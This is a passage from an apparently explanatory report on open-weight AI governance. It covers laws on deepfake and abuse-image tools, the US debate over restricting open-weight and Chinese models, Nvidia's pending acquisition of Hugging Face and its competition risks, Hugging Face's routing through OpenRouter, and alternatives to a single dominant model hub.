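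California's AB 621 goes further by letting people sue a company that knowingly helps a deepfake pornography service to operate. The law presumes that a supplier is acting knowingly if it keeps serving such a business for more than 30 days after receiving evidence. A hub that runs a nudification app on its own servers looks more exposed under this law than one that only stores an adapter, although section 230 might still give it a defence.

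In the United Kingdom, making or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent is already a crime. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Hosts that don't know they are storing such a tool have a defence if they remove it quickly once they find out. This offence is much easier to apply to an adapter than the EU's ban, because prosecutors don't have to show that the file is a complete system or that anyone has made an image with it.

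### The dispute over restricting open weights

The American dispute began with Chinese models. In 2025 the US Department of Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have effectively barred American companies from using their models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

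Bessent also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that the US had no detailed safety standards for its own models yet. Axios also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

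On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort. The first signatories included Hugging Face, Reflection, Mistral, Arcee and Black Forest Labs, as well as Microsoft and Meta. They argued that:

- open weights let companies and universities build on advanced models without paying to train their own
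- competition between many developers and hosts lowers prices
- customers who hold the weights do not depend on one supplier
- defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use
- outside researchers can find and fix more faults when they can examine a model.

The signatories admitted that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still opposed "premature restrictions". They wanted the government to fund computing and shared evaluation tools, and to punish unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general.

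Google and OpenAI signed within days, which left Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated" for a ban (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). In the statement Anthropic published, he argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or foreign armies. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

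Amodei also disputed the letter's claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The best example for his position is biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine could take years if a model helped someone make a dangerous virus from widely available materials. The letter's argument is stronger for software, because a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and sometimes fix it within days. Tests before release could show what a model can do, but not whether attackers or defenders would make better use of it.

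The sides are closer than the dispute suggests, because no prominent participant defended a ban on all open-weight models. Even Reflection's founders accept some limits. According to 褚, Misha Laskin thinks that once models pass a certain level of risk, industry and government should together set the terms on which developers may release them.

Mandatory testing could still affect open models much more than closed ones. A closed developer can pass by adding filters and monitoring its customers, but an open developer has to show that its model is safe even after someone removes the safeguards. Some open-weight models would probably fail a test that equally capable closed models passed. That would be fair if the extra danger is real, though it would amount to a ban on that release. Anthropic would gain from this because it sells closed models, just as Nvidia gains when more companies need chips,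 but their arguments have to be judged separately from those interests.

Amodei says testing should exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The exemption would help Arcee more than Moonshot or Reflection, which are also start-ups but want to match the best models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

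A ban on Chinese models would hurt many smaller American companies directly. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on a model from Z.ai, and Cursor built Composer 2 on one from Moonshot. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would also be a "big problem for doing research".

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes paying for safer alternatives instead. The US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met set standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Closed developers could also sell smaller companies the right to distil their models. The proposal would address the funding problem that pushes open developers towards restrictive licences, and give them a reason to spend money on safety tests.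 But it depends on safeguards that survive tampering, which nobody has yet shown to work on the largest models.

American rules could not control models that Chinese companies publish outside the United States. Amodei concedes that mandatory testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

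## Who owns the hubs and what depends on them

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, but the sale has not been completed. According to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces to make open-weight models easy to run* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face publishes every major open-weight release. Its ownership therefore matters even to developers who have never paid the company.

### What a hub controls besides storage

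A hub decides the order in which visitors see models. Someone who searches for a small Korean language model gets a ranked list and probably opens only the first few entries. Sorting by downloads favours models that are already popular, and downloads are very concentrated. A trending list gives newcomers a better chance, but the hub chooses the formula for ranking them.

The hub also publishes download statistics, which start-ups can show to investors. If the hub changed what counts as a download, a company could suddenly appear to have lost half its users.

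People depend on the hub more through software than through its website. Hugging Face maintains the Transformers library, which most large language model releases use, according to Willison, who considers the company a good steward of it. Programs that use the library download models by name from Hugging Face unless the user sets another address. The library's maintainers also decide which new architectures it supports. A developer with an unusual design has to get the code for it accepted into the library or ask users to run a separate script, which cautious users may refuse to do.

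Hugging Face also helps people run models without downloading them. Its model pages list outside companies, called inference providers, that run a given model for a fee. Companies that aren't listed have to find customers some other way. When the hosting company Baseten joined in August 2026, Hugging Face added it to the model pages and to its Python and JavaScript libraries (Hugging Face, 2026).

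Finally, the hub's owner sets the content policy. A large company might be able to negotiate over it, but a small developer generally has to accept it or leave.

### What a smaller developer could lose

Suppose a start-up publishes a model the size of Arcee's 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large and keeps it only on Hugging Face. If the hub closed the start-up's account, copies already downloaded would still work, but programs that fetch the model by name would fail on any new machine. The start-up could upload the files elsewhere within days, but other people would have to change the address in their own code. The start-up would also lose the model's discussion page and the visible links to models derived from it.

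A lower ranking would do slower damage. Nothing would stop working, but fewer people would find the model. The start-up would have trouble proving that the ranking was the cause, because it might have lost users to a better competitor instead.

A price change could be the most expensive. Sacra's *Hugging Face Channel and Threat* points out that Hugging Face built its large developer base around free hosting. At 16 bits per parameter, the start-up's model takes up 800 gigabytes, so 10,000 full downloads would transfer 8 million gigabytes. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, roughly what a big cloud company charges for large volumes, this would cost $400,000, or 2% of what Trinity cost to build.

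Larger companies can pay such bills more easily, but they also use the hub. Microsoft, for example, owns GitHub but still offers its cloud customers models from Hugging Face.

### The agreement with Nvidia

Nvidia signed the agreement on 2 September 2026, and Huang announced it and its $12.93 billion price the next day. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders, and up to $1 billion in Nvidia shares would go toward retaining employees, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

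Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, approached Huang over the summer after deciding that the company needed more computing power, support and visibility. National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion* puts Hugging Face's annualised revenue at about $150 million, so shareholders would receive roughly 80 times that. This price is hard to explain by present income, so Nvidia must expect the hub's revenue to grow a great deal or the hub to help Nvidia's other businesses.

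Nvidia was already a shareholder in Hugging Face, having invested in 2023 alongside Google, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce, when the company was valued at $4.5 billion. A hub with several competing shareholders is less likely to favour one of them than a hub with a single owner is to favour its owner.

Huang promised that:

- developers could choose their own models, software, clouds, hosts and chips
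- nobody would need Nvidia's chips to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it
- the site would continue to support open models from every developer.

Delangue told CNBC that the goal was to run an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia, as DW reported.

On 28 October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition. Officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the hub to hurt rivals (Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions. The department declined to comment.

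On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Regulators have yet to approve it. EconoTimes also reports that Huang left as chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December, and that Delangue said the changes had not derailed the plan. Huang's promises would be worth more to users if they also bound the company under any other chief executive.

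### The competition concern

The argument against the purchase has five steps:

1. **Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips.** Hugging Face itself uses them for the paid hosting it offers developers, according to Fortune (2026).
2. **Nvidia publishes models.** Huang counts more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, and calls Nvidia the largest contributor there. Its models compete with those of smaller developers.
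3. **Nvidia funds other developers.** It has invested nearly $50 billion in companies that develop advanced models, its finance chief said in August (Fortune (2026)). It also owns part of Reflection.
4. **Nvidia would own the distributor.** It would control the rankings, the default settings and the libraries, and could see which models were gaining users before anyone else did.
5. **Nvidia could therefore use the hub to protect its other businesses.** For example, it could make new features work first on its own chips, or use private data to decide which start-up to buy or copy.

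The first three steps are well established, partly by Nvidia's own statements, and the fourth would follow from the sale. The fifth is a prediction about how Nvidia would behave.

Nvidia's best reply is that it has little reason to damage the hub. Driving away Mistral or Moonshot would reduce demand for its chips. Developers could also leave if they thought the site was unfair, and Nvidia would then have paid $12.93 billion for a much less useful business. Nvidia's hundreds of free models are some evidence that it benefits from a healthy hub.

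This reply is convincing about models but much less so about chips. Nvidia gains from a popular Mistral model only if people run it on Nvidia hardware, so it has little reason to help users switch to AMD, a competing chip-maker. Huang promised that Nvidia chips would not be required, but Nvidia could keep that promise and still make them the easiest choice, for example with a "run this model" button that leads to Nvidia hardware by default. EconoTimes describes a stronger commitment, that the hub would not prioritise Nvidia's hardware. But Huang did not say in his post who would check whether Nvidia was keeping its promises or how long they would last.

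Nvidia's record with other purchases is still in dispute. In 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. After AI specialists raised concerns, Nvidia promised to keep access open. The Justice Department has looked into that purchase too, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. Officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If they found that it did, the fifth step would be much more plausible, because Nvidia would already have used its chips to sell other products. So far officials have only asked questions, which is not evidence of wrongdoing.

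Almost any buyer that could afford Hugging Face would have a similar conflict of interest. Before the agreement, observers thought Microsoft, Google and Amazon might also be interested, according to 虎嗅网's *两个“AI角斗场”加起来卖出1500亿天价，巨头图什么？* (2026). All three sell cloud computing and make models. Regulators could approve the Nvidia purchase on condition that Hugging Face treats rival chips equally and keeps other developers' private data away from Nvidia's sales and investment staff. These conditions would address the main dangers better than a general promise of openness, provided someone outside Nvidia could inspect the hub's systems.

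The purchase also exposes Nvidia to more political risk. The company has warned that government limits on open-source AI and on models of Chinese origin could harm the business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face is an American company, so it would have to obey such limits under any owner. But Nvidia needs the US government's permission to sell advanced chips in China, so it might give in to informal pressure over a Chinese model more quickly than an independent hub would.

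### How far the GitHub comparison holds

Microsoft bought GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018. Many programmers worried that Microsoft would favour its own software and cloud products. The European Commission approved the purchase without conditions, partly because it expected programmers to move elsewhere if Microsoft made GitHub less open. GitHub is the best precedent for Nvidia's promises because it continued to host Microsoft's competitors and remained the main site for open-source code.

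However, GitHub lost its independence in August 2025, when its chief executive announced plans to leave and Microsoft moved GitHub into its AI engineering division instead of naming a successor. An owner can also keep a site open but use its contents in ways that uploaders didn't expect. GitHub had used public code to help build Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, which angered some of the programmers who wrote that code.

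The comparison is weakest on hardware. Most programs on GitHub run on ordinary processors that several companies make, and Microsoft did not control their supply, but Nvidia dominates the supply of the chips that large models need. A model is also harder to move than a program. A programmer's working copy of a project normally includes its whole history and may take up a few megabytes, while Kimi K3 takes up 1.6 terabytes. The threat that users will leave, which the Commission relied on in 2018, is therefore weaker for Hugging Face.

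### The link with OpenRouter

On 16 November 2026, Hugging Face began sending language model requests through OpenRouter, which passes each one to a company that runs the model. It had previously used its own router, which chose the fastest available provider by default, according to its *Inference Providers documentation*.

A request now goes through these steps:

1. A user's program names a model and identifies the user with a Hugging Face access token.
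2. OpenRouter compares the providers that run the model on current price, speed and reliability. It has more than 80 providers in all.
3. It sends the request to one of them, and tries another if the first fails.

Users can still choose a provider by adding its name to the model name, or exclude providers in their settings. By OpenRouter's own measurements, the new routing reduced errors from lack of capacity by 46% and the wait for the first token by 16.9% (らぼまる, *Hugging Face、OpenRouterと連携 オープンウェイト運用強化*, 2026).

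Smaller developers gain customers for their models without building a hosting service. But a company such as Mistral or Reflection that hopes to earn money from hosting may become just one of several listed providers. Sacra argues that automatic routing moves the customer relationship from the host to the router.

The quality of answers can also vary a lot between providers, and price, speed and reliability don't measure it. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) compared OpenRouter's published scores for one DeepSeek model on 7 September. DeepSeek's own service scored 90% on a test of scientific knowledge and 81% on a test of tool use. DigitalOcean, running the same weights, scored 75% and 58%. Hosts may score lower because they run the model at lower precision or have faults in their software. A user who gets a bad answer is likely to blame the model, and a little-known developer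 has less of a reputation than DeepSeek to protect it from that blame.

The hub also takes on some responsibility for what providers do with users' data. On 22 November, six days after the switch, OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers after security researchers found evidence that some providers had lost data or broken their own data policies. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the company withdrew "zero data retention" status, its label for services that promise not to keep prompts, from 125 endpoints (single models as offered by single providers), some only as a precaution. The researchers found no break-in at OpenRouter itself.

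OpenRouter could act within days because every request passes through it. A hub could use the same power against a harmful model, much as it can shut down a Space. But a mistaken decision could make a developer lose its paying users at once.

The payments company Stripe announced in August that it was buying OpenRouter, for around $8 billion according to 虎嗅网. OpenRouter (2026) promised to keep treating all models equally. If both purchases go through, Nvidia will own Hugging Face, where many requests begin, and Stripe will own OpenRouter, which routes them. Separate ownership makes it harder for Nvidia to steer work towards its own hardware. Nvidia has a motive to try, since Fortune suggests that Hugging Face could help it use spare cloud capacity it has guaranteed to pay for. Hugging Face could also replace OpenRouter as easily as it replaced its own router.

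### Alternatives to a dominant hub

| Alternative | What it would protect | What moderation it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | Access if an American hub or government blocks a model | Hugging Face's decisions would not apply, and Chinese rules would |
| Mirrors | Access during an outage, a price rise or a mistaken removal | Removals and warnings on the original site might not reach the copy |
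| Peer-to-peer copies | Access even if every hub removes the model | Nearly all of it, since no one can delete every copy |
| Public or foundation-run hosting | Independence from companies that sell chips or models | Little, if the host has enough staff to review complaints |

ModelScope is the only one of these that already offers a full general hub, with its own search and software. Moonshot or Z.ai would naturally turn to it if the United States restricted Chinese models. It is a poor alternative for developers worried about Nvidia's conflicts of interest, because Alibaba, which runs it, also makes chips, sells cloud computing and publishes Qwen.

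Mirrors host copies of models from another site. They are most useful to universities and companies that need exactly the same version for years. But someone who finds malicious code in the original has to warn each mirror's operator separately. A mirror could automatically delete whatever the original hub removes, but it would then also repeat mistaken removals.

Peer-to-peer sharing, such as BitTorrent, lets people download pieces of a file from each other instead of from a central server. Mistral released its first model this way in 2023. The method is cheap for the developer and very hard to censor, and a hash lets users check that they received the right file. But without a central server, a woman who discovered an adapter trained on her face would have nobody to ask for its removal. Unpopular models can also disappear once no one is sharing them.

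Public hosting could keep most moderation and remove the commercial conflict of interest. A foundation could publish its ranking formula and let an independent panel hear appeals. Public AI, a non-profit, runs models from Swiss and Singaporean public institutions, but Hugging Face (2025) announced it as a provider on the Hugging Face hub. People can run some models on Public AI's service, but it doesn't give them a separate place to find and store models. A foundation large enough to replace Hugging Face would need steady funding for storage and downloads, and governments that paid for it might expect a say in what it removed.

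A smaller developer can protect itself fairly easily by publishing its weights on two hubs from the start, as Moonshot does, and listing the files' hashes on its own website. The model would then stay available if one hub failed or raised its prices. This would help much less if a hub ranked the model low, since people would still have to know that the second copy existed. To limit how much using several hubs weakens moderation, hubs could share the hashes of files they remove for malware or sexual abuse, and each could decide disputed cases for itself.
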